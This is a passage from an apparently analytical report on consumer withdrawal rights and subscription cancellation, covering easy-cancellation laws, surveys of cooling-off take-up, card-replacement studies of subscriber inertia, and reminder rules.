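The acknowledgement gives the buyer proof that he withdrew in time. Until now, a buyer without a copy of his e-mail might not have had that proof. The withdrawal function doesn't help a buyer who waits until the twentieth day, and EU consumer law has no general requirement for a button that ends a contract from then on.

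That may change, as the European Commission has scheduled a proposal for a Digital Fairness Act, expected to cover subscriptions and manipulative design, for the last quarter of 2026. In Britain, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 includes rules on subscriptions, but the government delayed them and said in 2025 that they would not apply before autumn 2026. The rules require traders to let customers cancel without any step that is not reasonably necessary. They also give customers a new 14-day cooling-off period when a free trial becomes a paid contract or when a contract renews for a year or more. This additional period is unusual because it comes after the customer has had the service for a while.

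### Compliance and effects

Some companies do not comply with easy-cancellation rules. After the German law took effect, consumer associations checked several hundred sites and sent formal warnings to companies whose cancellation buttons were missing, hidden or defective. In early 2024, an international network of consumer agencies reviewed 642 subscription websites and apps and found at least one possibly manipulative design practice on nearly 76 per cent of them. The review covered sign-up as well as cancellation, in countries with very different laws, so its results indicate how common such practices are but not how well any particular cancellation rule works.

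No one appears to have published cancellation counts from before and after any of these laws, which would show how many more people cancel once leaving becomes easy. Regulators also seem to know little about cancellations. In a March 2026 notice, the FTC asked the public how many people cancel each year, how often they try and fail, how long it takes them, and how much they spend on subscriptions after first trying to leave. These figures are needed to judge whether the 2024 rule would have been worth its cost. Economists have estimated how many subscribers stay through inertia, but not by comparing cancellations before and after a law like these.

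Even an accurate count of cancellations would need interpreting. If cancellations doubled after a law took effect, some of the increase would come from people who had tried and failed to cancel under the old process. Some might also come from people who now cancel with little thought because they can rejoin in a minute, which is also a benefit, but a smaller one.

### What companies object to

Companies' most successful objection has been cost. A seller has to rebuild web pages, retrain call-centre staff and keep records, and the $100 million threshold is not high when thousands of businesses have to do this. The FTC replies that the present arrangement is also expensive, because the rules differ for online, telephone and paper sales, and state laws add their own requirements. This is a fair reply for a national company, which might prefer one federal standard, but it applies much less to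 a small local gym. In 2026 the FTC asked for separate cost figures for small businesses and asked whether it should exempt some industries altogether.

NCTA, the cable companies' trade association, has argued that customers may not understand what they lose by cancelling, for example when they buy television, internet and telephone service as a bundle. An accidental click could be worse for someone with a monitored burglar alarm. These concerns justify a confirmation page, but not making customers wait on the phone to cancel. The German and European designs already require customers to press a second button before the contract ends. Stating once on the confirmation page which services will stop would address most of the remaining concern.

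Retention offers are a better argument for the industry. A subscriber who would leave at $15 a month but stay at $10 benefits from being offered the lower price, and a law banning such offers would deny him the discount. The FTC seems to take this argument seriously. It put off its proposed restriction in 2024, and in 2026 it asked how many people accept these offers, how much they save, and how much longer cancelling takes for those who refuse. California's law suggests that the conflict is smaller than either side claims, because a seller can show a discount without hiding the way to cancel. The only offers that would become less effective are those that depend on making customers sit through them.

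Steptoe's *FTC Reopens Negative Option Marketing Rulemaking, Seeks Comments by April 13, 2026* also raises the legal objection that the 2024 rule would have let the FTC seek civil penalties for misrepresentations unrelated to the subscription terms. For example, a streaming service that exaggerated its picture quality could have been fined under a rule about cancelling. That seems a good reason to narrow the rule, but not to drop the cancellation requirement.

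Businesses also defend the negative option itself. Publishers and retailers told the FTC that it gives them predictable revenue and spares customers interruptions in service. Christopher Mufarrige, who directs consumer protection at the FTC, agrees that such subscriptions can lower transaction costs, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FTC Seeks Comment on Potential Updates to Negative Option Rule*. Few people, for example, want to renew their electricity contract every month. Customers who want the service keep these benefits when cancellation is easy, though businesses may well lose the predictable revenue that came from people who could not work out how to cancel.

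### Noticing and wanting

Equal-ease rules compare the procedures for joining and cancelling, but customers join and cancel in different circumstances. When a customer joins, an advertisement has caught his attention and a web page prompts him to decide. Nothing similar prompts him on the day he ought to cancel. The man with the film service paid from February to September because he had forgotten about it, and one-click cancellation would have saved him no money until he looked at his bank statement.

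Reminders address this, but lawmakers have been less willing to require them. The FTC proposed requiring a yearly reminder in 2023 but left it out of the final rule, saying it would seek more comments. California requires one. New York City requires notice before some long contracts renew, between 15 and 45 days before the last date to cancel. It also requires notice before free trials of more than a month end. A reminder at least gives the customer another chance to decide, but if he doesn't open it, his silence still counts as consent.

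Easy-cancellation rules help only people who notice the arrangement they are in and want to leave it. They work well for an angry gym member who has to post a form to cancel, but however prominent the cancel button is, they don't help an employee who was restless until an AI system made him content with his job, because he no longer wants to leave.

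## How often buyers use a right to withdraw

Few American buyers appear to undo a doorstep sale, yet online shoppers in Germany send back between a quarter and half of the clothes they order. Both groups have time to change their minds, so having the right explains only a small part of how many people use it.

Take-up figures need careful reading because researchers have counted different things. Some counted sellers who remembered a withdrawal, others counted contracts, and an Australian survey counted adults who had withdrawn from anything in two years. Counting sellers is especially misleading when firms are small. A contractor who signs 20 contracts a year and loses an average of 1 per cent of them to withdrawal will have no withdrawals in about four years out of five, so he may say in good faith that his customers never withdraw.

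### The surveys of 1969 and 1981

The earliest study comes from Connecticut, where buyers had one day to withdraw. A note in the *Yale Law Journal* (1969), which Sovern summarises, found only seven dealers who said that customers had used the right. Two of the seven said it had happened more than three times since the law took effect. Legal Aid lawyers had seen no client within the one-day period.

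The sample was small, probably about 45 dealers, since 40 said they had let customers cancel even before the law, and they made up about 90 per cent of those responding. Because of this older custom, if a customer telephoned the next morning and got her money back, the dealer may have seen it as an ordinary cancellation rather than a use of the statute. The Yale researchers thought the main problem was that one day was too short, because most buyers reconsider only after the goods arrive or the work is done, and a seller could wait a day before delivering. They doubted that three days would change much.

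The FTC sponsored two surveys of its three-day rule in 1981, seven years after the rule took effect. For one, the Public Sector Research Group questioned more than 1,400 consumers and found that none had used the rule to withdraw from a purchase. About 16 per cent had bought something from a doorstep seller in the previous year, 31 per cent had bought at a "product party", and 12 per cent had bought from a salesperson at work.

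The survey shows that buyers very rarely withdrew, but not that they never did. Sixteen per cent of 1,400 is about 230 doorstep buyers, and a sample of that size would contain no withdrawals about one time in ten even if 1 per cent of such buyers withdrew. Adding the party and workplace buyers makes a rate of 1 per cent less likely, though some of their purchases may have cost less than the rule's $25 minimum.

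It also found that 81.8 per cent of buyers received the item after the three days had passed, so their right to withdraw expired before they had seen what they had bought. Only seven people said they were dissatisfied before the item arrived.

For the other survey, Walker Research interviewed 112 executives of direct-selling companies. Of these, 100 estimated how many contracts customers had cancelled within three days, and their answers averaged 11,935 per company, or 0.3 per cent of all their direct-sales contracts. These numbers imply about four million contracts per company, so a few very large firms with many small orders probably dominate the percentage. The count is probably also too low, because 35 per cent of the executives either didn't know whether their company had had cancellations or left the matter to distributors.

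Among the 47 executives who reported any cancellations within three days, the average rate was 6 per cent, but seven put their rate at 20 per cent or more. Only 2 per cent of executives thought the rule had increased cancellations.

### Sovern's survey of 2010

Sovern's research assistants telephoned 1,875 businesses in 2010: 1,735 home improvement contractors, 100 gyms and 40 debt-management firms. Two hundred businesses agreed to answer questions, none of them debt-management firms. Of these, 155 said they gave customers written notice of a right to cancel, and together they had given out at least 162,546 notices. Sovern wanted to survey doorstep sellers, the target of the early rules, but few were left.

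Of the 155 businesses, 35 per cent said buyers never cancelled within three days, and another 29 per cent said fewer than 1 per cent did. Another 8 per cent put the figure between 1 and 2 per cent, and 10 per cent answered in words such as "very slim". Only 3 per cent said 10 per cent or more of their buyers cancelled.

Nine out of ten businesses that Sovern's assistants called did not take part in the survey. Sovern admits that those who took part without pay were probably more conscientious than the rest, so their customers may have had less reason to cancel. Fourteen of the 200 respondents mentioned high-pressure selling by their competitors without being asked. The respondents also answered from memory, and sellers may not want to remember customers who changed their minds.

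How often buyers withdraw also depends on the trade. Consumer Affairs Victoria's *Cooling-off periods in Victoria* (2009) includes interviews with Australian housebuilders, who regarded their customers' five-day right as irrelevant. Between 20 and 25 per cent of their customers pulled out, but they did so during the 12 to 15 weeks of quotes, soil tests and drawings before the contract. Americans buying a new roof probably sign sooner, but they too may have had a visit and a quotation first. Low take-up among contractors' customers is therefore a poor guide to how often buyers withdraw after a salesman closes a deal in one evening.

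All 155 businesses in Sovern's study said they gave buyers written notice of the right to cancel, but 51 sellers never mentioned it aloud. Of these, 53 per cent said that buyers never cancelled, compared with 27 per cent of the 106 who mentioned the right at least sometimes. The difference is statistically significant, and Sovern recommends that lawmakers also require spoken notice.

The sellers in this comparison chose whether to mention the right to cancel, so it was not an experiment. Those who mentioned it may have had more customers, and so more chances to see at least one cancellation. Some may also have mentioned it because a buyer was already wavering. One respondent said he did so when a buyer was "hemming and hawing", and such doubts could explain both why the seller raised the right and why the buyer cancelled. Another avoided the subject because "psychologically you may induce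 a cancellation", which suggests that sellers who stayed silent may differ in other ways too.

Spoken notice can also bring in buyers who would otherwise have said no. A telecommunications company told Consumer Affairs Victoria that 20 per cent of its customers withdrew while its sales teams were using the cooling-off period to win over hesitant buyers. After the company trained its staff to stop, the rate fell to 5 per cent. The sales pitch caused the higher rate, so that rate is not evidence that customers had become better informed.

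Sovern's treatment of vague answers is a smaller problem. Eleven sellers, all of whom spoke about the right, answered "few", "very slim" or something similar, and he counted them as having cancellation rates of 1 to 5 per cent. With this coding, 43 per cent of the sellers who spoke had a cancellation rate of at least 1 per cent, compared with about 20 per cent of the silent ones. If "very slim" meant less than 1 per cent, the first figure falls to about 33 per cent, and chance could plausibly explain the remaining gap in samples this small. The difference in how often the two groups answered "never" does not depend on the coding.

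To measure how a spoken mention of the right to withdraw affects how often buyers use it, a researcher would have to randomly select some of one company's customers after they had signed and have the salespeople mention the right only to them.

### A higher figure from Victoria

Take-up is not low everywhere. Consumer Affairs Victoria, the Australian state's consumer agency, surveyed 1,500 adults by telephone in mid-2008. It chose 600 at random and selected the rest to include enough people who had bought something with a withdrawal right or had used one, then weighted the answers to represent the state. Nineteen per cent of adults said they had used such a right in the past two years. The figure fell to 8 per cent after the researchers checked what these people had bought and when they had cancelled.

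About 43 per cent of adults had bought or withdrawn from something covered by the law. So nearly one in five people with a right to withdraw used it at least once, a far higher share than any of the American averages. The rate per contract must be lower, because a household that signed four contracts and withdrew from one counts as a user. The drop from 19 to 8 per cent also shows that people's memories of their own withdrawals are unreliable, and the researchers had no company records to check the rest.

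The higher figure is still believable. Gas and electricity contracts accounted for 59 per cent of the withdrawals, and a household can test an energy offer with one telephone call. A woman the report calls Mandy signed with a doorstep salesman, got a better price by ringing her existing supplier a few days later, and withdrew from the new contract with nothing to send back. Buyers in Victoria also had ten days to withdraw from doorstep and telephone sales. Only about half of those who withdrew did so within three days of signing, so many of the others would have missed an American deadline.

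Some buyers use the right without withdrawing, so a count of withdrawals misses them. Zack bought an alarm system and then learned that he needed an extra power point costing $150. The salesman ignored his calls, but the company agreed to pay after Zack sent a fax threatening to withdraw. Debbie signed with a mortgage broker chiefly to make him leave after he had been in her house for up to two hours, so her withdrawal did not reflect a change of mind. She asked him whether there was a cooling-off period before she signed, and she cancelled the next morning.

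### Online returns

Online shoppers undo purchases far more often. According to Euro Security's *EHI study on shipping and returns management in e-commerce* (2023), online retailers surveyed by the research institute EHI got back between 6 and 10 per cent of articles on average. In fashion the average was between 26 and 50 per cent, and some rates reached 75 per cent. In his preface to Karl's dissertation, *Analyzing and Managing Consumer Returns* (2025), the logistics professor Eric Sucky gives the same figures for German online fashion, very likely from the same survey.

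These percentages do not measure regret, because buyers also return items they never meant to keep. A woman who orders a coat in three sizes and keeps one returns two thirds of her order but still has the coat she wanted. Retailers tolerate this as part of the business. In fashion, they can usually sell between 76 and 99 per cent of returned items as new, because buyers return most of them after trying them on, not because of a fault.

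Neither source separates withdrawals under the European 14-day right from returns that shops accept voluntarily. The two overlap, since a shop that allows 30 days has little reason to ask whether a return on the tenth day falls under the statute or its own policy. Retailers in the EHI survey paid the return postage in 64 per cent of cases, so many returns take place on better terms than the law requires.

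American return rates allow a rough comparison, because the FTC's rule does not cover online sales and returns of online purchases depend largely on shop policy. Sovern cites a 2008 industry estimate that put the return rate for online retail at about 7 per cent, and a 2012 figure that put returns at 8.77 per cent of the value of all American retail sales. Both are within the EHI average of 6 to 10 per cent. The years and methods differ, and the 2012 figure includes unwanted gifts and some fraud, but the similarity suggests that shops would accept many returns even without a withdrawal law.

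Much of the contrast with doorstep sales is probably due to when the cooling-off period begins. An online shopper in Europe can try on a coat before deciding whether to keep it, but an American doorstep buyer's three days may run out before the goods arrive, so she can reconsider only the price and the salesman's promises. Even ten days can be too few. Louise, another Victorian, bought an education package for her children for about $8,000. They lost interest in it some time later, and she said she would have needed more than ten days to find out whether it was useful.

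Withdrawing is also easier for the online shopper, who prints a label and doesn't have to speak to anyone, than for the doorstep buyer, who has to write to somebody who recently sat in her living room. Online shoppers get more practice too, whereas few people hire a roofer often enough to get used to cancelling. Sucky, in the preface to Karl's dissertation, describes how free returns and long return periods let customers use their homes as dressing rooms, which increases both sales and returns. Someone who sends back clothes every month knows how to do it and may plan to when she orders. Almost all the Victorians who had withdrawn before said that they would do so again.

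### Four explanations for low take-up

Low use of the right to withdraw would be a good sign if buyers were content with their purchases. Fred McChesney interpreted the FTC's surveys this way in 1984. Sovern quotes him as saying that buyers were "overwhelmingly satisfied with their purchases" and that the rule addressed problems that did not exist. An AI provider could make the same argument if few users reversed a change.

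The 1981 consumer survey gives McChesney some support. Seventy-eight per cent of buyers were very satisfied, and most of the 28 who were less satisfied did nothing about it, usually because they "weren't that dissatisfied". But buyers gave these opinions after owning the goods for a while, when attachment may already have made them like the goods more. The Victorian survey found more doubt. In that survey, 24 per cent of all buyers had second thoughts, as did 37 per cent of doorstep buyers and 49 per cent of the 61 who had bought by telephone. Many of these doubts came well after the purchase, and the most common reason people gave for not withdrawing was that the cooling-off period had ended. McChesney's explanation therefore fits the first few days better than the months that follow.

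The right may also have made sellers behave better, so that buyers rarely need it. Supporters told the FTC before 1972 that complaints had fallen sharply in states with cooling-off laws. The president of the Maryland Consumers Association said it had received no complaints about home sales since the state's law took effect. These were impressions from people who wanted a national rule. Of the 53 executives in the Walker survey who knew their company's pre-1974 practices, 81 per cent said the company had already let customers cancel, usually for longer than three days. So the rule probably changed little at the better companies. A witness from a direct-selling company told the FTC that the worse ones would carry on as before because they could tolerate occasional cancellations.

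That objection seems right for a seller who loses one sale in 300, but not for one who loses one in five, as the telecommunications company in Victoria did before it retrained its staff. Withdrawals can discipline sellers only if they are frequent enough to cost them a significant amount of money.

Some consumer protections help even people who ignore them. *Can Cost-Benefit Analysis Help Consumer Protection Laws?* (Sovern 2014) gives the example of hygiene grades on restaurant doors. Some studies found less food-borne illness after cities introduced the grades, apparently because owners cleaned their kitchens to avoid a bad one, though a study of New York found no improvement. A cooling-off right puts less pressure on doorstep sellers because they have to worry only about the few buyers who cancel in writing on time, while a restaurant owner has to worry about every customer who might read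 the grade.

The only direct comparison of buyers with and without the right concerns telephone sales, which cooling-off laws covered in only some American states by 1981. In those states, 76.6 per cent of buyers were very satisfied, compared with 69.6 per cent elsewhere, though the researchers warned that the samples were small. People in states without a law were slightly more likely to think they had three days to cancel, so the difference in satisfaction can't be due to buyers knowing their rights.

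Many buyers do not know they have a right to withdraw. In Victoria, 34 per cent of all buyers and 43 per cent of telephone buyers did not know about it when they bought. Yet only 3 per cent of those with second thoughts gave ignorance as their reason for not withdrawing. Another 16 per cent said they hadn't thought about it, which may sometimes mean the same thing. In the FTC's consumer survey, 80 per cent said the seller had told them about the right before they agreed to buy, and 43 per cent could name the three-day limit without prompting. They still did not use the right, so ignorance cannot be the whole explanation there.

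Clear notice may matter more where buyers have signed under pressure. A representative of a company that sold wealth-building courses at seminars, for between $3,000 and $6,000, told Consumer Affairs Victoria that the company had once promoted a cooling-off period and around 70 per cent of buyers then applied for a refund. The company stopped promoting the period. This is one person's recollection of one occasion, but it casts doubt on the idea that buyers are nearly always content.

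Inertia could explain why some people who know about the right and regret the purchase still do nothing. Of the roughly two dozen dissatisfied buyers in the 1981 survey, 27 per cent thought acting wouldn't do any good, 27 per cent did not want to offend the salesperson and 19 per cent said it was too much trouble. In Victoria, 9 per cent of those with second thoughts said withdrawing seemed too hard, and 5 per cent felt intimidated by the seller. Inattention is harder to find in surveys like these because people seldom remember what they failed to notice. Records of subscription payments give better evidence of it.

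Sellers also make it harder to withdraw. An introduction agency, which finds partners for single people, said that about three clients a month tried to withdraw. Its staff rang them to discuss their concerns, and only one in three then withdrew. In another case, a man bought holiday vouchers by telephone and decided the next day to cancel. The company told him that he had to wait for the package to arrive by post, but he was about to be away from home for four weeks. His sons tried to cancel for him and took the vouchers back to the company's office, but he got a refund only after Consumer Affairs Victoria stepped in. A count of completed withdrawals would leave out every customer who gave up partway.

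On this evidence, few American buyers withdrew mainly because the period ended before most of them had a reason to be unhappy. Some who were unhappy in time still didn't withdraw, out of ignorance or inertia. A third explanation, that sellers improved, has the weakest support.

If ignorance and inertia are important causes of low take-up, the harm extends beyond the buyers who fail to withdraw. Sovern argues that lawmakers may think the right to withdraw has solved the problem and stop looking for a better remedy. Sellers can exploit the same mistaken belief. During litigation with a borrower over a loan, the lender First Alliance defended itself in the press by pointing out that the borrower had had two opportunities to rescind.

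None of these studies asked buyers on the last day of the period whether they still wanted what they had bought. Asking this, and having a company test two changes on randomly chosen customers, would largely distinguish the four explanations. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it accounts for most of the low take-up.

| Explanation | Do many buyers want to withdraw on the last day? | Does a clear reminder of the right increase withdrawals? | Does a one-click exit increase them further? | Do similar buyers without the right regret more purchases? |
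|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | No | No | No | No |
| Better seller behaviour | No | No | No | Yes |
| Ignorance | Yes | Yes, a lot | Not much | No |
| Inertia | Yes | A little | Yes, a lot | No |

The last column is the hardest to fill in, because a company cannot find out by itself how its rivals would sell if the law were different. A researcher would need to compare regret before and after a state introduced a right, using states that made no change as a control. A single energy supplier with a few thousand new customers could probably fill in the other columns in a month, if it were willing to lose some of those customers.

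## Why people keep paying for subscriptions they no longer want

Bank statements show whether someone paid for a subscription, but not whether they wanted it. Someone who has forgotten about a film service pays the same monthly charge as someone who uses it every night. To tell them apart, a researcher needs a month in which the subscription ends by default, so that only people who want it enough to act will keep it. This happens by accident when a bank replaces a payment card.

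### When a bank replaces the card

A replacement payment card has a new expiry date and security code, and sometimes a new number. The subscriber usually has to give the new details to each company that charges her, and if she doesn't, the subscription ends. In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) used card replacements to study ten large American subscription services in fields such as entertainment, security, retail goods and newspapers. They call the services A to J because their agreement with the card network that supplied the data forbids naming the companies.

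The data run from August 2017 to December 2021 and cover about 30 per cent of the services' subscribers. The researchers selected people whose card was replaced 6, 12 or 18 months after they signed up, and followed 635,021 subscriptions for about two years. In an ordinary month, the average service lost 2 per cent of its original subscribers. Around a card replacement, it lost 8 per cent a month for two months. The loss was probably spread over two months because the researchers could not date each replacement exactly. At service I, the monthly loss rose from 1 per cent to 15 per cent.

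People probably did not move their subscriptions to another card while they waited for the replacement, because they went back to using the same accounts for everyday purchases. Grocery purchases on those accounts were as frequent in the months after the replacement as before it, and petrol purchases were almost as frequent. The researchers could not check this directly, because they could not link one person's separate accounts.

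The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Inactive Consumers in Subscription Markets* (2022) found much the same across a wider range of services, tracking 117,000 subscriptions to 1,225 services over three years. A subscription was 70 per cent more likely to end if a card payment failed. After 1,000 days, 14 per cent of these subscriptions were still running, compared with 32 per cent of the others. People who are short of money might have more failed payments and also cancel more, but in the authority's survey only 7 per cent of those with a rejected card gave a financial reason. The authority also notes that the provider of a popular Danish direct-debit service once advertised that it helped companies keep customers four to seven times longer than other payment methods did. The advertisement doesn't establish that the effect was real, but it does suggest that companies wanted a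 payment method that would keep customers longer.

Neither study shows that everyone whose subscription lapsed had wanted to leave. Some may have liked the service, but not enough to enter their new card number.

### Inattention and switching costs

Because the same drop could have two causes, Einav and colleagues built a model of each. Both start from the subscriber's net value, *v*, which is what the service is worth to her this month minus its price. It is positive when she joins, and then it drifts:

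*v*(this month) = *ρ* × *v*(last month) + a random shock

*ρ* measures how much of last month's net value carries over to this month. It is close to 1 at most of the ten services, so people's liking for a service changes from month to month with no strong tendency to rise or fall.

In the inattention model, the subscriber makes an active choice each month with probability *λ*. When she does, she cancels if *v* is negative. In months when she makes no active choice, she pays regardless of what the service is worth to her. In the month after a new card arrives, however, every subscriber has to choose.

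In the switching-cost model, she considers the subscription every month, but acting on her decision takes time and trouble worth *κ* to her, which is close to what exit cost means here. She therefore cancels only when *v* falls below −*κ*. When her card is replaced, staying requires the effort instead, so she keeps the service only if *v* is above *κ*. If her net value lies between −*κ* and *κ*, she does nothing, so she keeps paying in an ordinary month and her subscription lapses when the card changes.

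The estimates of *λ* average 0.18 across the ten services, so a typical subscriber makes an active choice about once every five and a half months. They range from 0.04 at service I to 0.50 at service G. The researchers simulated ten years of subscriptions and compared the revenue with what the companies would earn if every subscriber made an active choice each month. Inattention raised revenue by 87 per cent on average, with increases ranging from 14 per cent at service G to 230 per cent at service B, where subscribers stayed for 14.2 months instead of 3.9.

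The switching-cost model gives a larger average increase, 120 per cent, with a range from 17 to 259. But it uses a different baseline, in which the subscription lapses every month unless the subscriber makes the effort to renew it. Some people who mildly like the service would then let it lapse, so the extra 120 per cent includes payments from people who were content to pay as well as from people who wanted to leave.

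The card data cannot show which model is right, because both fit well, although the inattention model fits slightly better at half of the services. But the estimates of *κ* are implausibly large. At the median service, *κ* is 0.8 times the average net value that new subscribers start with. At three services it is at least three times that value, and at service B it is roughly 200 times. *κ* would probably have to be even larger to explain why people who think ahead stay subscribed, since they would put up with some trouble once to avoid a loss every month. The researchers also cite a survey in which nearly 90 per cent of consumers underestimated their monthly spending on subscriptions. They conclude that inattention probably matters more, but acknowledge that the evidence is circumstantial.

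Inertia costs some people more than others. About 1.4 per cent of the cardholders had used their card for a cash advance, an expensive way to borrow that the researchers treat as a sign of low financial sophistication. Using the inattention model, Einav and colleagues estimate that inertia more than triples the revenue from these people on average and nearly doubles the revenue from everyone else.

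These revenue figures depend on several simplifications. The models hold fixed who signs up, what the service costs and what it offers, all of which might change if people stopped paying by default. The assumption that subscribers who leave never return exaggerates the effect of inertia, since about a fifth of those who left for two months or more came back during the study. The assumption that every subscriber had to make a choice when her card changed may understate the effect, because some companies can obtain new card details automatically. If only three quarters of subscribers had to choose, the average revenue gain in the inattention model rises from 87 to 108 per cent.

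### One subscriber's unwanted payments

Suppose a service costs $15 a month, and a subscriber stops valuing it that highly and never changes his mind. With *λ* at 0.18, the chance that he overlooks it next month and pays is 0.82. The chance that he also pays the month after is 0.82 × 0.82, or 0.67, and so on. Adding up all the months gives the number of unwanted payments he can expect to make:

(1 − *λ*) / *λ* = 0.82 / 0.18 ≈ 4.6

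At $15 each, that comes to about $68. If he is as attentive as service G's subscribers, he wastes about $15, but at service I's rate he wastes more than $300.

Suppose a law lets him cancel with one click. If inattention is the only reason he keeps paying, he still wastes $68, because the button doesn't make him think about the subscription sooner.

If switching costs are the whole cause, one-click cancellation also solves the problem. Suppose a subscriber pays $15 a month for a service worth $9 to him, and cancelling takes $10 worth of trouble. In the model, he compares that trouble with this month's $6 loss, so he keeps paying until the service is worth less than $5 to him. With one-click cancellation, he leaves at once.

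Real subscribers probably have both problems, and each makes the other worse. A subscriber who notices the charge, spends ten minutes on hold and gives up will pay this month and then probably forget again. With *λ* at 0.18, that failed attempt costs them one payment now and an average of 4.6 more before they next think of it, a total of about $83 that an easy cancellation would have saved.

A company that can no longer make cancellation difficult may also try to influence *λ*. *Automatic Renewal Trials and Rationally Inattentive Customer* (2025) offers a theory in which a seller chooses the length of a free trial mainly for its effect on whether customers are attentive when it ends.

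### Whether people foresee their inertia

In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), the economists DellaVigna and Malmendier used entry-card records to study 7,752 members of three New England health clubs. Members who paid more than $70 a month went about 4.3 times a month in their first six months. They paid $17 a visit, when they could have bought a ten-visit pass at $10 a visit. Those who eventually cancelled did so an average of 2.31 full months after their last visit, and paid $187 in fees over that time. Cancelling meant sending a note or going to the club, which the researchers valued at less than $15 of a member's time.

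The clubs also offered an annual contract, which expired unless the member signed up again. Monthly members paid more for the freedom to leave at any time, yet they were 17 per cent more likely than annual members to be enrolled after 14 months. Annual members had been slightly keener at the start, which should have made them more likely to stay. Automatic renewal seems to have mattered more than the freedom to leave, though the difference in enrolment was no longer clear by the 27th month.

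DellaVigna and Malmendier attribute much of this to overconfidence. People expect to exercise more than they will, and expect to cancel promptly if they don't. In a separate survey, 48 people at a shopping mall predicted an average of 9.5 gym visits for the next month. The sample was small and made up of different people, but their prediction was more than twice the actual average for the clubs' members.

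The study covers only people who joined a gym, however, so it misses anyone who refuses to sign up because she knows she will forget to cancel. *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia* (Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain, 2026) includes such people because its experiment began before readers subscribed. The experiment ran between May and August 2018 and involved 1.4 million readers who had reached the paywall of a large European newspaper. Each reader saw an offer of a two-week or four-week trial, either free or for €0.99. For some readers, chosen at random, the trial would become a paid subscription unless they cancelled, while for the rest it would end unless they renewed. The price eventually rose to €34.99 a month, and readers had to telephone, write or use a contact page to cancel.

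Automatic renewal reduced the number of readers who took out any subscription during the trial period by 35 per cent. Over the whole study, which continued for 20 months after the trial, 23 per cent fewer readers ever subscribed. Both groups had to enter their payment details, so reluctance to hand over a card number cannot explain the difference. An earlier draft by Miller and colleagues, from 2023, reported smaller reductions of 24 and 10 per cent, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

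Readers who accepted automatic renewal behaved much like the gym members. For several months after the trial, readers offered automatic renewal spent more days subscribed than the others, even though fewer of them had signed up. Of 85 people who stayed on after one of the two-week trials, about half did not open the newspaper's website in the next fortnight. Miller and colleagues estimate that an inert subscriber who wants to cancel has an 85 per cent chance of failing to do so in any month. That corresponds to a *λ* of 0.15, close to the average from the American card data, but it applies only to the roughly 46 per cent of readers they classify as inert.

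They also estimate that about 92 per cent of inert readers know they are inert. This figure deserves more caution than the fall in sign-ups, because the model allows only three types of reader: those who always act on time, those who don't and know it, and those who don't and don't know it. It leaves out readers who half suspect they will forget. Some readers may also have refused the offer because it annoyed them. The researchers found signs of this, since the newspaper seemed to lose some of its most promising readers for good, long after the trial terms had stopped mattering.

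The two studies are easier to reconcile than they seem. People who overestimate their own diligence sign up more readily, so they make up a larger share of subscribers than of the public. A study of existing customers will therefore overestimate how naive people in general are.

The experiment suggests that the card study overstates companies' gains. The newspaper earned only about 2.5 cents more per reader from automatic renewal, and by the sixteenth month the difference was no longer statistically significant. But the readers who stayed away did not lower the bills of those who signed up. Some readers who would have enjoyed two weeks of free access also go without it because they worry they will forget to cancel.

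### Periodic choices and reminders

The most direct remedy for inattention is to end a subscription at regular intervals unless the subscriber actively renews it, which recreates the effect of a new card. Einav and colleagues simulated such a rule. They calculate that requiring a choice every six months would cut the excess revenue by 45 per cent in the inattention model (44 per cent using the rounded averages below) and by 48 per cent in the switching-cost model.

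| How often the subscriber must choose | Extra revenue from inertia, inattention model | Extra revenue from inertia, switching-cost model |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 87% | 120% |
| Every 24 months | 80% | 110% |
| Every 12 months | 67% | 92% |
| Every 6 months | 49% | 63% |
| Every 3 months | 28% | 30% |
| Every month | 0% | 0% |

A yearly choice removes less than a quarter of the excess in either model, because most people who lose interest in a service would still have to wait months for the next choice. If the man with the $15 service lost interest just after renewing, a choice every six months would lower his expected waste from $68 to $43. The expected waste would be lower still if the next choice was closer.

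This remedy burdens people who are happy with their subscriptions. They must renew repeatedly, and a customer who misses the message could lose a home security service she relies on. For digital services, Einav and colleagues suggest a milder version that requires active renewal only for accounts that have been dormant for some time. That looks like the better rule where a company can see whether anyone is using the service, because it would reach people who have forgotten a subscription without bothering those who still use theirs.

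Easy cancellation and a periodic choice about whether to renew both rely on what the subscriber wants at the time, even if the service itself has changed what they want.

Reminders are a gentler option, since a customer who ignores one keeps the service. Since February 2020, Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, has required broadband, telephone and pay-television companies to tell customers when their minimum term is ending. Ofcom's *Helping customers get better deals* (2021) reports that the share of broadband customers who were out of contract fell from 40 per cent in September 2019 to 35 per cent a year later. Most of the change came from people signing a new contract with the same company, and few switched to another.

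The fall took place over a single year, 2020, and could have had other causes. Ofcom later used statistical methods to isolate the effect of the notices on new contracts, and ISPreview's *End of contract letters by UK broadband ISPs boost re-contracting* (2022) reports increases ranging from 3 percentage points at TalkTalk to 13 at Plusnet. The notices got some people to act, but according to *End of contract notifications boost re-contracting*, many customers signed up again at higher prices, and only Sky's customers saw a significant fall in their monthly bill. Hardly anyone who receives a broadband notice wants to give up the internet, so these results show that a message can get customers' attention but are weak evidence of how many forgotten subscriptions it would end.

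Sending more reminders can also annoy people enough that they block them. In a field experiment with a charity, Damgaard and Gravert (2016) found that reminders increased donations but also led substantially more people to leave the mailing list. They estimate that each reminder caused people who gave nothing annoyance or discomfort equivalent to losing $2.35. At that rate, monthly reminders about a $15 subscription would be like taking about $28 a year from a contented customer, and she might well block them before she needed one.

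## What happens to a buyer's judgment during the withdrawal period

A reminder can make a buyer reconsider a purchase, but whether she cancels depends on what she thinks of it by then. A cooling-off period is meant to help because she should judge the purchase better on the third day than when she signed, once the effect of the sales pitch has faded. But by the third day she may already have the vacuum cleaner at home, and people tend to value things more once they own them. The delay therefore helps a buyer with a bad bargain only if the effect of the pitch fades before she becomes attached to the product.

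### How enthusiasm fades

In 2000, Rekaiti and Van den Bergh gave three economic reasons for a cooling-off period. A doorstep seller faces no competition in the buyer's home, knows more about the goods than she does, and can rush her into a decision she would not make calmly. They also assume that her preferences later return to what they were before, which matters mainly for the rushed decision.

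Why would a sensible adult buy on the strength of a mood that she knows will pass? Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, answer that people know which way their tastes will change but underestimate by how much. They call this projection bias and express it as a weighted average:

predicted value = (1 − *α*) × value in the future state + *α* × value in the present state

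If *α* is 0, the person predicts her future tastes correctly, and if it is 1, she expects them never to change.

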